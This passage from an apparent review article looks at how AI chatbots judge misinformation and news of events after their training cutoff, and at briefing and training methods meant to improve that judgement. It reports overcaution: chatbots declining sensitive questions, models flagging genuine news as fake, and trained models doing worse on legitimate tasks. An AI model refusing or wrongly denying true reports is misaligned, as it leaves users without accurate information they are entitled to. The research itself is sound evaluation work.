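Counting refusals as failures can also mislead. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. They attribute the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots declining questions on subjects Beijing considers sensitive. A hypothetical chatbot that declined 40 of 100 questions and repeated 13 false claims would fail 53 times, but it would repeat fewer falsehoods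 than one that answered every question and got 24 wrong. Refusing to discuss Taiwan is a serious fault in a news source, but it is a different fault from believing propaganda.

Full Fact's August analysis, mentioned at the start, also used fake content and false claims. But its fact-checkers have also recorded a chatbot rejecting genuine content. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok accepted a false caption placing the fire in Israel, and separately insisted that a genuine photo of the fire was AI-made. An audit that used only false captions would have missed the second mistake.

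Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a broader benchmark. Full Fact staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers to 22 of the questions for accuracy, consistency and whether the model recognised that its knowledge might be out of date, among other criteria. None of the models repeated the main falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive questions, but some presented outdated rules or figures as current. The questions cover subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, so the benchmark is a better test of how models handle stale knowledge than of how they react to surprising news.

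Zhang and Stadie asked models whether passages were fabricated. The models flagged the invented articles, but they also flagged nearly half of the genuine news, behaving rather like model B. If the test had included only invented articles, the models would have looked like excellent detectors.

### Teaching a model how false claims persuade

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a way to help a model tell true claims from false ones when they concern events it can't have learned about. They sorted the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy. They turned the results into a briefing on which strategies are common and which tend to appear together. The briefing ended with a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false.

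They then gave GPT-4o-mini 280 claims about events after its October 2023 cutoff. GPT-4o had written 240 false claims. The other 40 were true claims from news outlets and official sources, similar in length and about the same events. The model rated how believable each claim was on a scale from 1 to 7, answering as each of 50 simulated American adults.

| GPT-4o-mini's average rating | True claims | False claims | Gap |
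|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 4.03 | 3.25 | 0.77 |
| Full briefing | 4.69 | 2.63 | 2.06 |

Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, so discernment improved. It also improved on a third measure, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim was rated higher than a randomly chosen false one, which rose from 68% to about 81% (counting ties as half). Only asking the model to consider accuracy did not change the gap in belief between true and false claims.

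The reminder mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the model learned the strategies without it, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 but its rating of false ones didn't, so the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. Honest reports, such as those of an epidemic, can be frightening too, so a developer who only warns a model about manipulation may make it worse at judging real news.

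GPT-4o-mini had no search tool and the events came after its cutoff, so the briefing couldn't have helped it recall the facts. The briefing must have helped it use the wording and general plausibility of the claims. The gain was slightly larger for false claims on which the model reported having no reliable facts. The gap for those claims had been only 0.28 before the briefing.

The same design makes it unclear what the model learned. GPT-4o wrote every false claim, while the true ones came from published sources, so part of the gain could come from recognising how GPT-4o writes when it is told to mislead. Guo and colleagues say that the result applies to AI-generated misinformation and still needs to be tested on falsehoods people write. Claims about the same event can also differ widely in how surprising they are. If the false ones were more surprising, a model could have scored well by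 distrusting surprising claims, a habit that produces false denials.

People benefited much less. In an experiment with 749 American adults, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gain was larger, at 0.42, for claims that people found unfamiliar, and the briefing didn't reduce their belief in true claims.

### Ways to train the skill

A briefing has to be in the prompt every time, whereas training changes the model itself. Kanaan and colleagues trained two small models to refuse 249 false notices and to act on 249 genuine counterparts. Including both kinds should discourage a model from refusing everything. The training reduced harmful actions on real scams and false claims that the models hadn't seen, but the models also did somewhat worse on legitimate tasks. The protection was weaker when the models didn't rate credibility first,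 and for one of them it varied between training runs. The notices were about matters such as payments and schedules, so the study doesn't show whether the method helps with a surprising report of a coup.

Another approach is to train a model on the conclusions of an ideal reasoner. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model chooses one of three flights for a user, then sees which one the user preferred. From the user's choices, it can gradually work out how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. A simple program can do this perfectly with Bayes' theorem.

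One copy of the model had trained on that program's recommendations, and another on the flights the users preferred. The first copy made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model did little better than the one in three expected from guessing. Training on the users' preferences can work less well because the evidence early in a conversation may favour one flight when the user wants another. Training on the user's choice can then lead the model to draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

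News has the same problem. If a rumour deserved a 9% probability but turned out to be true, training the model to believe it would teach the wrong lesson. Training it to answer 9% would avoid this, and might help with the undersized updates that Imran and colleagues measured. But the flight program has a complete list of possible preferences and how each leads to a choice, whereas nobody knows the exact prior probability of a coup or how often a website invents one. Researchers could start with simulated newspapers whose error rates they set themselves. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only flight recommendations, so we don't yet know whether the skill would carry over to surprising news.

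Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, trained models to judge what somebody could have known on a given date. A model asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 should leave out Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company, but models often mention it. During training, the model read a question, a date and a possible answer, and learned to point out any fact from after the date and say whether the answer was acceptable. This reduced the share of answers or claims that revealed later facts by about 42 percentage points in one Qwen model and 38 in a larger one.

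In Ding and colleagues' test, a model must hold back later facts that it knows. This is nearly the reverse of judging news, where it must allow for later facts that it doesn't know. Both tasks require the model to consider when a fact became available. A model with that habit might realise that it couldn't remember an event from after its cutoff, and stop treating the gap in its memory as evidence against the event. But it might also learn to object to anything dated after the cutoff, and so make more false denials. Ding and colleagues didn't test their method on surprising news, so a developer who used it would need to check whether it increases false denials.

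The easiest measure is to tell the model its cutoff and today's date. Ding and colleagues found that the explicit instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" prevented more leaks of later information than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that both worked better before the question than after it. This favours stating the dates explicitly in the system prompt, which comes before the question. But these prompts asked the model to pretend it was a past date, and van Adrichem and colleagues' experiment on stated years measured which year models named and which tenses they used. Neither study tested whether a model judges surprising reports better once it knows how old its knowledge is.

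The matched test could measure this. One group of conversations would have no date in the system prompt, and another would have the date and the cutoff. A third would also have a sentence explaining that the model can't have heard of events after the cutoff and that their absence from its memory is not evidence against them. Without search, the extra lines can't help a model tell perfectly matched reports apart, but they could lead it to express uncertainty instead of flatly denying reports, which would improve the Brier score. With search, they could also raise d-prime if they lead the model to look up reports it would otherwise have denied.
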